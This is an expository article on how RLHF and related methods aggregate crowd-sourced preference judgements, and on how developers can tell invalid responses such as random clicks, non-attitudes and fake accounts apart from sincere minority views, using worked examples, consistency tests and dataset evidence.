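# Invalid responses and minority views in crowd-sourced preference data for AI alignment

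## How many people's judgements become one training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems to produce outputs that people judge to be good. Developers use it mainly on language models, the systems behind chatbots. They collect judgements from many contributors, including paid annotators and members of the public who take part in a consultation. The preference data consist of the contributors' recorded answers about which outputs, or which rules for AI behaviour, they prefer.

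Some of those answers don't show what anyone prefers. A contributor may click without reading, misread the task, or have no opinion on the question. Other answers are sincere views that few people share. Both kinds appear in the same file in the same format, so a developer who cleans or averages the data is deciding how to treat both.

Contributors' judgements reach a model in two ways. Contributors can compare outputs, and a model learns from the comparisons, or they can write or rate rules and criteria, which developers apply in training or evaluation.

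### From comparisons to a reward model

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes four steps that turn comparisons into a training signal. Contributors rank several outputs against some criterion, such as harmlessness. If more than one person ranked the same output, the developer combines their rankings. The developer then fits a reward model, a second model that gives any output a numerical score. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that it produces high-scoring outputs more often.

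The data used in these steps record little about each judgement. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) represents each item as a prompt, two candidate answers, and a label of 0 or 1 that marks the preferred answer. Contributors often provide more detail than that. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes an early Anthropic project that used an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. The developers still reduced each rating to a binary choice before fitting the reward model.

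To get from binary choices to scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model. It assigns answers A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, and makes the probability of preferring A the logistic function of the difference:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

A gap of 0 means an even split. A gap of 1 means that people choose A about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Adding the same constant to every score does not change these percentages, so a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of the alternatives.

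The reward model is fitted by minimising the total penalty across comparisons, where each penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the contributor's choice. If the model scores A above B by 1, the penalty is 0.31 for a label favouring A and 1.31 for a label favouring B. The label for B also shifts the gap between the scores about 2.7 times as much, so the gap settles at 1 only when 73% of labels favour A. A label that goes against the current scores has this larger effect whether the contributor disagreed or made a mistake.

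Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same pairs to update the language model directly, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. An answer's score is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the updated model and its probability under the original model. DPO still uses the Bradley-Terry formula, so it combines people's judgements in much the same way.

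### From rules to a model

Coyne's main example of the other route is Constitutional AI. Designers write a list of principles, and a language model applies them to outputs to produce the rankings that annotators would otherwise supply. In Collective Constitutional AI, the principles are selected not by the designers but by an outside body, chosen because it represents the public or has some other source of legitimacy. Inverse Constitutional AI uses a language model to extract principles from people's existing comparisons. Developers also use rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a particular prompt. Lambert classes these as a form of AI feedback.

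Invalid input is still a problem when people vote on principles. A careless vote usually changes nothing, but if it tips the result, it affects every output to which the principle applies, whereas a careless comparison shifts the scores of similar answers a little.

### One score for everybody

Suppose 100 contributors compare two replies to a user who has asked whether to tell an elderly parent about a terminal diagnosis. Reply A advises telling the parent at once, and reply B advises following the family's custom, even if that means saying nothing. Seventy contributors choose A and thirty choose B. For this pair alone, the best-fitting score gap is the one for which the formula gives 70%, which is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

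That figure combines the judgements of a hundred people, although nobody held a vote. An aggregation rule is any procedure that turns many people's judgements into one result, and fitting a shared score is such a procedure. Fitting combines judgements even when a developer collects only one label per pair, because labels from different people on similar prompts affect the same scores.

Liu and colleagues state the usual assumption that each label is a random draw from the whole population, and that the probability of choosing A is that population's preference for A. Two different populations can then produce the same data: one in which everyone picks A seven times out of ten, and one in which seventy people always pick A and thirty always pick B. Both give a reward gap of 0.85, and reinforcement learning on that gap favours reply A for every user, including the thirty who reject it.

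Where several people label the same pair, Coyne notes that the developer can pass on either the majority result or the percentage. Passing on the majority result removes the thirty before any fitting starts. (With more than two answers, a pooled score behaves much like a Borda count, one of the voting rules that a later section compares.)

### Invalid responses and minority views

The 70–30 split doesn't show how people made their choices. Suppose 65 of those who chose A read both replies and preferred A. Of those who chose B, 25 read both replies, preferred B, and would choose it again next month. The remaining ten people chose without reading the replies, and five of them picked A and five picked B.

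Those ten are random responders, contributors whose answers have no relation to the content of the question, and each of them gave an invalid response: one that does not carry the judgement that the record attributes to it. The 25 hold a minority view, a sincere and stable judgement that fewer contributors hold than the prevailing one. Half of the invalid responses agree with the majority. Validity concerns the link between an answer and a judgement, and the popularity of the answer does not settle it. (Random clicking is only one kind of invalidity; the next section covers the others.)

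Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, write that RLHF assumes each person has a preference, the task captures it, and combining answers recovers the true signal. An invalid response means that the person had no preference or that the task failed to capture it. The 25 had preferences, and the task captured them. Their answers are evidence against there being one true signal to recover.

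Whether an answer counts as valid also depends on what the developer asked for. Coyne quotes OpenAI's researchers as writing that they were aligning InstructGPT, an early RLHF model from 2022, to their own preferences. On that project, a contributor who reported a sincere personal preference against the researchers' instructions gave an invalid answer. The same answer would count as valid in Anthropic's work that year, where researchers mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit.

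How much damage do ten random responders do? Liu and colleagues model carelessness as coin-flipping. If contributors attend to a share η of the items, and a share p of attentive answers favour A, then the recorded share for A is

$$\eta p + \frac{1-\eta}{2}$$

In the example, η is 0.9 and p is 65/90, or 72%, which gives the recorded 70%. Coin flips pull every result towards an even split and shrink the gaps between scores, but on average they do not change which answer wins. Real errors may be less evenly spread. In one dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent contributors rated content as less harmful, so their errors did not simply cancel out.

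### Three ways of handling invalid responses

Developers can remove responses or contributors before aggregation (exclusion), or keep a response but reduce its effect on the result (down-weighting). They can also estimate the judgements of groups or individuals separately, then either combine the estimates or keep them separate (separation).

If a developer could identify the ten random responders exactly, excluding them would leave a split of 65 to 25 and raise the gap from 0.85 to 0.96. Counting each of the ten as half a person would raise it to 0.90. If the developer instead removes ten people because they disagree with the majority, all ten come from the thirty who chose B, and on average about eight of them are sincere. The split becomes 70 to 20 and the gap 1.25, which is further from the sincere gap of 0.96 than the original 0.85 was.

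Separating the groups would give one score gap for people who favour telling the parent and another for those who favour family custom. Someone must still decide which gap to use for a given reply. To form the groups, the developer also needs more answers from the contributors, or facts about them, because a single choice of B does not show which of the thirty contributors read the replies.

All three can act at several points between the contributor and the finished model.

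| Stage | Exclusion | Down-weighting | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiting and collecting | Turn away applicants, ban contributors | Give less work to unreliable contributors | Recruit enough people from each group and record who answered |
| Combining labels, or votes on rules | Delete responses | Count some responses as less than one | Tally each group on its own |
| Fitting a reward model or running DPO | Leave suspect pairs out of the fit | Shrink their penalty | Fit scores by group or by person |
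| Evaluating the finished model | Drop unreliable raters | Weight raters | Report results by group |

Early projects differed in how they chose annotators. By Coyne's account, the InstructGPT team screened applicants by their agreement with its own researchers, with 75% as a soft threshold. Anthropic's team did not filter on agreement and banned only a few people whose work was very poor. Buyers can also exclude data by the batch. Lambert describes a typical purchase of preference data as weekly deliveries over about six weeks, with buyers expecting to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones.

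*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that excludes ratings automatically at the fitting stage. It pairs the reward model's predictions with the recorded ratings and gives each pairing a penalty that grows with the distance in meaning between the two texts and the difference between the predicted and recorded ratings. The method pairs only a fixed share of the data, leaving out the items with the highest penalties. These tend to be ratings that contradict those of similar texts, which can include sincere minority ratings as well as mistakes. Pan and colleagues tested the method by randomly flipping up to 20% of the labels. The tests show how well it copes with errors, but they have little bearing on minority views because randomly flipped labels don't reflect anyone's opinion.

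### Where developers still use this data, and how noisy it is

Human comparisons are now one of several training signals. Lambert divides post-training, the work that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant, into three methods. Instruction tuning uses example answers, preference tuning covers RLHF and related methods, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical result is correct. AI-generated comparisons have also replaced some of the human ones.

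Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) write in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* that RLHF has historically worked for instruction tuning and safety training. For tasks such as deep research or trip planning, where success is a matter of degree, they find that relying on rankings alone can make even an approximately optimal result impossible, even with plentiful, clean data. Ghafouri and colleagues hold that preference data remain central in safety training, personalisation and evaluation, which includes public sites such as Arena, where users compare two models' answers.

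Published noise rates for such data run from about 1% to nearly 50%, and much of that spread comes from measuring different things. Liu and colleagues cite rates above 20% in many datasets, based on sources from 2023. Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab, a program that flags labels a statistical model rates as implausible, on several public datasets. It flagged 3.6% of HelpSteer, 39% of Anthropic's HH-RLHF and 48% of SHP, all three labelled by people. A high rate may reflect bad labels, but it may also reflect a subject on which people differ or a statistical model that predicts poorly.

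Ghafouri and colleagues instead compared the scores each contributor gave to near-identical items, and counted the pairs of scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot replies, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were that far apart. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, 240 of 673 (36%) were. The PluriHarms figure overstates the problem, because four of its seven pairs of prompts differed enough in meaning that one prompt deserved a higher rating. On the three equivalent pairs, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points. This kind of check has a large advantage over Cleanlab's because contributors with firm minority views pass it.

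The choice of noise rate matters because some methods take it as an input. Robust DPO, a variant that corrects for flipped labels, needs the flip rate ε in advance, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 5% to 20% as the range that covers most real annotation noise. With $L(A,B)$ as the ordinary DPO penalty when A is the recorded favourite, the corrected penalty is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(A,B) - \varepsilon\,L(B,A)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

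On average, this has the same effect as replacing the recorded share for A, call it q, with (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε). Ten coin-flippers in a hundred produce a flip rate of 5%, since half of their answers are right by chance. With ε at 0.05, the recorded 70% becomes 72%, which is the sincere split. A developer who took all thirty choices of B for mistakes would set ε at 0.30. The corrected share for A would then be 100%, and the 25 contributors who sincerely chose B would have no effect on the result.

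## What makes a response invalid

Any estimate of the share of wrong labels depends on what counts as wrong. A response is invalid if the contributor made no judgement, judged something other than what the developer asked about, or was not someone the developer meant to ask. A sincere answer that most people find hateful is still valid in this sense, though a developer may have other reasons to leave it out.

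The cause of an invalid response matters because different causes shift the result in different directions. In the example of the terminal diagnosis, the sincere share for reply A was 72%, and ten of the 100 responses were invalid. Depending on the cause, the recorded share could be anywhere from 65% to 75%.

### How each kind changes the result

Ten random responders bring the recorded share to 70%, as in the original example. On a rating scale, random clicks pull averages towards the middle. If one rater in ten clicks at random between 0 and 100, a prompt that attentive raters score at 90 for harm averages 86, and a prompt they score at 10 averages 14.

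Off-task answers can all favor the same option. If the ten misread the instructions and choose the better-written reply, which happens to be B, the share for A falls to 65%. Unintelligible answers are mostly a problem where people write comments, as in a public consultation. They do little harm if the developer sets them aside, but software that assigns each comment to the nearest category can count gibberish as a vote.

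Other invalid responses are artefacts of the questionnaire, produced by its layout, wording or scale. If ten people always click the left-hand reply and A always appears on the left, the share for A rises to 75%. The developer can turn this bias into random noise without removing anyone by randomising the sides. The same ten people then split about evenly, and the share returns to 70%.

Answers from ineligible or non-human sources may be careful and consistent. The judgement exists, but it does not belong to a member of the population that the record describes. Ten submissions from one person with ten accounts, or from one language model, count a single opinion ten times. (The next section covers attention checks and the detection of AI-written answers.)

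Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, class lapses of attention, unclear guidelines and administrators' mistakes as noise, meaning unwanted variation that obscures an item's true label. They treat disagreement as signal when the task requires people to draw on their own beliefs and experience. For example, someone who miscounts how often "Susan" appears in a document is wrong, but someone who disagrees with the others about whether a sentence is sexist may not be. People also give careless answers on subjective tasks, so developers can't assume that every disagreement on such a task is signal.

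Psychologists and political scientists have studied two other kinds of invalid response for decades. One is the non-attitude, an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question. As Ghafouri and colleagues recount, Philip Converse reported in 1964 that when the same people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers on several issues barely correlated. Later work by Jon Krosnick suggested that people without an opinion answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and that adding a "don't know" option changes the results sharply. If these people choose arbitrarily, their answers add random noise to the data, but if they follow a shared cue, such as the more confident tone of one reply, their answers bias it.

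A constructed preference is a judgement that someone assembles when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. Paul Slovic set out this account in 1995. Some of the evidence comes from preference reversals, in which people choose A over B but then score B higher on a numerical scale. People also choose differently when they read "90% survival rate" than when they read "10% mortality rate", although the two mean the same thing.

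A contributor might think of honesty if the question about the diagnosis mentions the patient's rights, and of family duty if it mentions respect for elders. Each answer reflects something the person cares about, but the developer records it as a judgment of the replies. If every contributor sees the same wording, recruiting more contributors will not remove the wording's effect.

### Why validity can be a matter of degree

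Whether a contributor has an opinion is less clear-cut than whether the contributor is a bot. Suppose a developer asks a yes-or-no question twice and 80% of contributors give the same answer both times. It could be that 60% have a firm view and 40% flip coins, since half of the coin-flippers would match by chance. It could also be that everyone leans one way and gives their usual answer about 89% of the time. Two rounds of answers can't distinguish these explanations. Many responses are invalid under the first, while under the second each response is an unreliable report of a real leaning.

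Repeating a question more times helps to separate random answers from a preference that someone doesn't always follow. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the choices over as many as ten sessions in two weeks. In their second study, with 82 participants, people gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time on three choices where nearly everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% of the time on three controversial ones. Someone answering by coin flip would give their own most common answer about 59% of the time over twenty presentations, because one side usually comes out ahead by chance. Most participants therefore had some leaning even on the controversial choices, but many didn't follow it every time.

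Inattention doesn't explain much of this inconsistency. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger study of the same kind for *Moral Change or Noise?* and kept only the 1,227 of 1,410 participants who passed every attention check. The 404 of them who completed at least three sessions still departed from their usual answer to a repeated choice 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was harder. People who took longer were less consistent, the opposite of what careless rushing would produce.

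Unstable answers can also reflect a change of mind. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants used fewer of the patients' characteristics as the sessions went on, while others varied without any clear pattern. Those who used fewer may have settled on a principle or grown tired, and their choices alone do not show which. If someone has reconsidered, their old answer was valid when they gave it, but a model trained on it will follow a view they no longer hold.

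Contributors may also improve with practice. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two people re-rated 250 texts for subjectivity. Their second ratings correlated more closely with each other (0.68) than either person's did with their own first ratings, which suggests that they had come to understand the task in a similar way. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people who labelled techniques of social influence agreed only partly with their own earlier labels, which is consistent with learning. Their self-agreement was 0.44 overall, 0.51 for experts and 0.39 for non-experts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

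Answers can be very stable on a more concrete task. Participants in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) rated how similar two texts were on a five-point scale, and later saw some pairs again in reverse order. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original. A developer therefore needs to know how consistently ordinary, attentive people answer on a given task before treating one person's inconsistency as a sign that their responses are invalid.

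### Four categories and four tests

Ghafouri and colleagues apply the psychological findings to preference data. They place responses on a spectrum from no signal to strong signal and assign each category its own treatment. The last column shows how they classified 44 inconsistent cases, which the next subsection discusses.

| Category | Source of the answer | Recommended handling | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
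| Non-attitude | No preference; the person answers because the task requires it | Exclude or down-weight | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A judgement assembled on the spot | Improve the questions and interpret with caution | 14 |
| Measurement artefact | Confusion, inattention or a flawed task | Fix the questionnaire or screen contributors | 4 |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, perhaps not yet settled | Train on it, with methods that can represent several views | 1 |

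The scheme has no category for ineligible or automated contributors, and the researchers who proposed it accept that its categories overlap. They call an inconsistency a non-attitude if they can think of no plausible reason, given the content, to prefer one score over another. They call it a constructed preference if the content raises considerations that favor different scores.

To place responses in these categories, they propose four consistency tests. Temporal consistency is the share of repeated items on which a contributor gives the same answer:

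$$\text{Temp}_a = \frac{\text{repeated items that contributor } a \text{ answers the same way}}{\text{all items repeated for contributor } a}$$

One measure of consistency is the share of repeated items that a person answers the same way. For a choice between two replies, chance would produce a value near 0.5, so a value in that range suggests non-attitudes. On a 100-point scale, answers within about 15 points count as the same. Framing consistency is the same measure applied to items that ask the same thing in different words, and a low value suggests constructed preferences. Order consistency compares answers when the two replies swap places, which helps identify people who click by position. Cross-item consistency is the correlation between a person's answers to different items that involve the same value, such as privacy.

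The simplest consistency check, which shows raters some items twice, is cheap. If a rating costs 50 cents, repeating 5% of the ratings in a 10,000-rating project adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per person, which is enough to identify most people who answer at random but too few to rank raters precisely by consistency. If someone's true consistency is 80%, a measurement from 20 items has a standard error of about nine percentage points.

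All four tests miss people who interpret the question differently but consistently. One contributor may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. Each could answer the same way every time, whatever the order or wording of the items. Psychologists call this measurement non-invariance, meaning that the same question measures different things in different people. Researchers can detect it by interviewing contributors about what they took the word to mean, or by looking for items that people from different groups with similar overall scores answer differently.

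A contributor who favors emotionally supportive replies gives an invalid answer if the developer defined "helpful" as informative, because that contributor is answering a different question. The same answer is valid if the developer let contributors interpret the word themselves, as Anthropic did, and it reflects a disagreement about what makes a reply helpful.

Stricter definitions can make raters more consistent without making their judgments more valid. Kraus and Kroll retell a story about researchers who worked hard to get raters to agree on categories of television violence. The raters did agree, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a conclusion few viewers would have shared.

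### Evidence from PRISM and PluriHarms

The inconsistency rates in the previous section, 19.9% for PRISM and 35.7% for PluriHarms, come from pairs of similar items that the same person had rated. Ghafouri and colleagues found the pairs with software that measures how close two items are in meaning.

The PRISM figure is hard to interpret. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical replies. In about half of the pairs, then, the person was scoring a different reply and may have had good reason to change the score. In an appendix that uses the same similarity threshold, 54.9% of 43,933 similar PRISM pairs are inconsistent. That share stays between 54% and 55% whether the prompts are loosely similar or identical, so something other than differences between the prompts probably causes many of the inconsistencies. Differences between the replies are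 an obvious candidate.

Better evidence comes from 44 cases in which one person scored the same reply from the same model to the same prompt more than once. The scores differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers called this a non-attitude because they could not think of a preference about a greeting that would explain such different scores. Another person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers called this a constructed preference because the answer can seem balanced or evasive.

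One of the measurement artefacts is a reply that only repeated the user's message. One person scored it 47 and then 1. In the only case in the "genuine" category, an AI agreed with a user's political statement, and the scores were 63 and 85.

The sample has only 44 cases, and the researchers classified them themselves. They considered the type of content, the quality of the reply, the pattern of scores, whether the criteria conflicted, and whether a real preference was plausible. They labeled all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and other generic exchanges as non-attitudes. This is weak evidence of what the contributors were thinking, because generic content was itself one of the reasons for choosing that label. A person might give a greeting 50 because it is unremarkable and 100 because nothing is wrong with it. The sample also includes only inconsistent answers, so the 57% labeled non-attitudes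 is not an estimate of how common non-attitudes are in PRISM.

PluriHarms contains three pairs of differently worded prompts that the researchers judged equivalent, yet 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. In the most extreme case, one contributor scored a request to override a reactor's boron controls at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

Two of these pairs had different effects on the average. For a pair about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of contributors changed their rating by more than 30 points, but the average ratings were almost equal, at 48 and 49. For the reactor pair, 24% made such large changes, and the average fell from 80 to 65. The individual changes cancelled out in the first case and added up in the second. A larger panel would steady the average for either wording of the reactor request, but it would not remove the 15-point gap between them.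 (One researcher judged which prompts were equivalent, and an expert might see a difference between the two reactor requests.)

A further analysis asked whether inconsistent people judge harm differently. PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so this time the researchers compared each person's ratings within a theme, such as privacy, with random selections of that person's ratings:

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the person's ratings within a theme}}{\text{expected variance of a random selection of the person's ratings}}$$

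People whose ratios were below the median rated content 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than people whose ratios were above it. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters tend to be more permissive.

The ratio may also reflect how well someone distinguishes between prompts. The privacy prompts in PluriHarms could include both a routine question about how a school records grades and a request for pupils' personal details. Someone who scores the routine question at 20 and the request for personal details at 80 has a higher ratio than someone who scores every privacy prompt at 85, and may have read the prompts more carefully. The 13-point gap shows that the two groups differ, but it doesn't show that the more permissive group's judgements are less valid.

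The same doubt applies to the paper's most striking figure. The researchers simulated panels of five contributors and took the majority's verdict on whether each prompt was harmful, using a cut-off of 50 points. They report that filtering out the less consistent half of contributors flips the verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Their appendix reports 17 flipped prompts when only the more consistent half served on panels and 11 when only the less consistent half did, but does not show how these counts lead to 18.6%. Small panels can easily flip on borderline prompts, and the researchers do not compare their result with randomly chosen halves. They also show no gain in reward model quality, which they call an open question.

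In a model covering 97 PluriHarms contributors, age, education, income, politics, religion and psychological measures explained almost none of the variation in inconsistency. Differences between harm themes accounted for more than four times as much variance as differences between people. The ratios also varied smoothly, with no separate cluster of bad contributors. A developer therefore could not solve the problem by screening applicants' profiles or removing a few obviously inconsistent people.

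### Could a richer noise model absorb the problem?

Statisticians can already give each contributor a separate reliability parameter and each item a separate difficulty parameter. One view is that a developer could handle inconsistency by adding such parameters to the Bradley-Terry model, without deciding what a genuine preference is. On this view, someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A.

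Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models are available and that the 75% reading is often right for constructed preferences. They object that a single noise model treats an answer with no information about values the same as an answer that is informative under one particular wording. The four categories require different actions, one of which is rewriting the questionnaire. They add that the inconsistency in PluriHarms is mostly in one direction, which standard noise models handle badly.

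The point about direction is the weaker one. A statistician can add a parameter for each contributor's leniency or for the effect of a wording, and the 13-point gap may reflect something other than error. The more serious difficulty is that estimating these parameters requires suitable data. If each contributor sees an item once, in one wording, a sincere choice of B and an arbitrary choice of B leave the same record. Separating them requires either an assumption about how people's answers relate across items or answers to repeated and reworded questions. A developer who has collected such answers can use a richer model and the consistency tests together.

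### Hard cases for the definition

A contributor who thinks both replies are bad may still have to pick one. If they choose A because it is less bad, their answer is a valid comparison, but it is misleading if the developer reads it as approval of A. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, so it cannot record that both replies were unacceptable.

Abstention is a valid response when the questionnaire offers it, because "I can't judge" accurately reports the contributor's position. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend an "unsure" option and advise against penalising people who use it. The developer must still decide how to count unsure answers. If 45 people choose A, 15 choose B and 40 are unsure, dropping the unsure answers gives A 75%. Splitting them evenly gives A 65%, which is also the average result if those 40 people had to choose and did so at random.

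Careful judgements can produce cyclic preferences, where someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, even though such preferences look irrational. For example, a cycle can arise when a contributor compares replies on accuracy, tone and brevity, and picks whichever wins on two of the three.

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Tone | B | C | A |
| Brevity | C | A | B |

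A contributor comparing three replies may prefer A to B for accuracy and brevity, B to C for accuracy and tone, and C to A for tone and brevity. These choices form a cycle, but each response is valid because the contributor could repeat it next month for the same reasons. No set of scores can reproduce all three choices, and a Bradley-Terry fit gives the replies equal scores, as if the contributor had no preference. A cycle is an unreliable sign of random clicking, since someone who flips a coin for each of the three comparisons produces one only a quarter of the time.

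The opposite problem arises when a contributor finds both replies acceptable. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, illustrate this with the year of Malaysia's independence. One person could accept both 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and 1963, when Malaysia was formed. They asked 20 Malaysian participants to mark each of three AI replies to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three participants judging each of 107 prompts. For 79% of the prompts, at least two replies were each accepted by two or more participants. Participants rejected all three replies in only 6 of the 321 sets of judgements.

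Chua and colleagues argue that picking a single winner hides this wider approval, and that forced choices can create the agreement that RLHF assumes. The 79% is less surprising given that participants accepted 65% of all replies. If they had accepted replies at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved replies. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that they had considered the alternatives. For example, participants approved of one reply about speaking Malay in a private company because it explained the tension between national identity and business norms.

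A contributor who finds both replies acceptable may still prefer one, in which case a forced choice is valid. The choice is invalid if the contributor has no preference but is recorded as having one. Suppose 80 of 100 contributors find both replies acceptable, 15 accept only A and 5 accept only B. If the 80 choose arbitrarily, A gets about 55% and the reward gap is 0.20. If all 80 prefer A slightly because of its formatting, A gets 95% and the gap is 2.94. Their choices are then valid, but the gap is large because so many people preferred A, even though most preferred it only slightly. A "both acceptable" option would reveal this, but the developer would get fewer clear comparisons from the same number of contributors.

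## Telling an invalid response from a minority view

Suppose a developer asks contributors 20 yes-or-no questions about how an AI system should behave. People who read the questions all agree on 10 of them, and a minority disagrees with the majority on the other 10. A member of the minority therefore matches the majority on 10 questions. A random responder also matches it on 10, on average, since each random answer has an even chance of agreeing. The developer can't tell these two people apart by how often they agree with the majority, and removing contributors for low agreement will usually remove both.

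Other comparisons can distinguish random responders from people who hold a minority view. Two members of the minority match each other on all 20 questions, and each gives the same 20 answers when asked again. A random responder matches other people, and their own earlier answers, on about 10. In any one of these comparisons, a random responder has a 0.6% chance of matching on 16 or more.

| Contributor | Matches with the majority, out of 20 | Matches with the majority on the ten agreed questions | Matches with others of the same kind, out of 20 | Own answers repeated, out of 20 |
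|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority member | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Random responder (average) | 10 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Someone who always clicks "yes" | 10 | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| Fake accounts that copy the minority | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |

(These figures assume that sincere contributors never slip, and that the majority answers "yes" to half of the questions in each set of ten.)

People who always click "yes" agree perfectly with each other and with their own earlier answers. They can still be detected because they match the majority on only five of the ten agreed questions.

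Nothing in the table of answers distinguishes fake accounts from a sincere minority. If one person runs ten accounts from a single list of answers, those accounts agree with each other, and repeat their answers when asked again, as consistently as a sincere group does. The operator can also vary the answers a little to avoid perfect agreement, which might look suspicious. Evidence that the accounts are fake has to come from outside the answers, for example from who holds the accounts and when they were opened.

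Sincere contributors sometimes give answers that don't match their own views. If everyone gives their own view 90% of the time, two members of the minority will agree on 82% of the questions, as will one person's answers to the same questions on two occasions. A developer who requires at least 15 matches out of 20 would then accept 2% of random responders and reject about 14% of sincere people.

Comparing contributors also requires that they label the same items. If 5% of contributors hold a view and five people label each item, only about 2% of items will be labelled by two or more people who hold it. A developer can solve this by giving everyone a common set of questions, but a single matching pair is still weak evidence of a shared view. Among 100 random responders there are 4,950 pairs, and about 29 of them would match on 16 or more questions by chance. A cluster in which everyone matches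 everyone else is much less likely to arise by chance. NUTMEG, a statistical model described in a later section, looks for agreement within groups of contributors. If only one contributor holds a view, the developer has to rely on that person's answers to repeated questions or ask for their reasons.

### Written explanations

The reason an annotator gives for an unusual answer can show whether it rests on a judgement. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) used such reasons to separate mistakes from legitimate disagreement in a language task. Annotators decided whether a premise made a second sentence true, made it false or left it open. The 500 pairs came from a dataset of items on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

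Four annotators labelled every pair and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, they saw everyone's reasons, including their own, with the names removed, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. The researchers counted a label as an error if nobody who had chosen it still accepted their own reason for it.

Some errors were obvious slips. One annotator justified a label on a sentence about Jesuits in Asia by writing that "the speaker does not understand", which has nothing to do with the sentence. Others were harder to judge. According to one premise, newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second sentence gave a price of up to $5. One annotator called this a contradiction and later rejected their own reason, although two of the other three annotators accepted it.

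Annotators stood by 1,712 of their 1,933 reasons (89%). Of the 878 distinct labels, 129 counted as errors. Removing these lowered the average number of labels per pair from 1.76 to 1.5, so most of the disagreement remained.

The annotators judged each other's reasons more strictly than their own, and as a group they accepted only 1,601 of the reasons. Peers or the writer rejected 153 reasons for the "left open" label, but the writer still stood by 92 of them. A developer who let peers decide would delete these 92. Some may be mistakes the writer missed and others may be minority readings, and a peer vote can't distinguish between them.

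Automatic detection had the same difficulty. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge the reasons given for labels, 46 of the 100 labels it rated most suspicious were errors. Random selection would have found about 15, and counting peers' approvals found 47. At least 43 of GPT-4's 54 false alarms were on pairs with more than one valid label, where people had good grounds to disagree. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may do better.

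A follow-up, *EVADE* (2025), uses language models to generate and check the explanations. This saves much labour, since the original annotators spent about 41 hours each, or roughly 20 minutes of combined work per pair. But a generated reason shows only that someone could defend the label, not that the contributor had that reason or any other.

The method needs care on questions of value. An annotator who withdraws a reason after reading other annotators' reasons may have spotted a mistake, or may have been persuaded by them, and being persuaded doesn't make the first answer invalid. Some people also explain firm preferences badly, while others can invent a fluent reason for a random click.

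### Repeated items, response times and background data

Repeated items are the most direct check on random clicking, if contributors don't remember what they chose. Ghafouri and colleagues advise placing at least 20 other items between the two showings, and using different sessions where possible. They also suggest using items with a clear answer to measure how much attentive people's answers vary.

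Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, set out what the second answer adds. They split a recorded label into four parts:

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

Here $Y_{ijt}$ is the label that person i gives item j on occasion t, and $\mu_j$ is the item's true label. The other terms are errors: $\beta_j$ comes from the item's difficulty, $\rho_i$ from the person's lasting tendencies, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ from temporary lapses, such as those caused by tiredness. In the paper's example, someone without medical knowledge marks a true claim about vitamin D as false twice. The same person marks a true claim about Venus correctly once and wrongly once. If the only round were the one with the lapse, the two errors would look the same. The second round shows that only the vitamin D error is stable.

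A stable minority may share a misconception, so stability doesn't prove that answers on a factual task are correct. It is better evidence on questions of value, where there may be no single true label. Chew and colleagues also fit a version of the model in which the true label can differ from person to person. Modeling the minority in the 20-question example requires something like this, because its members disagree with the majority on ten questions and agree on the rest. One general tendency per person couldn't describe that pattern.

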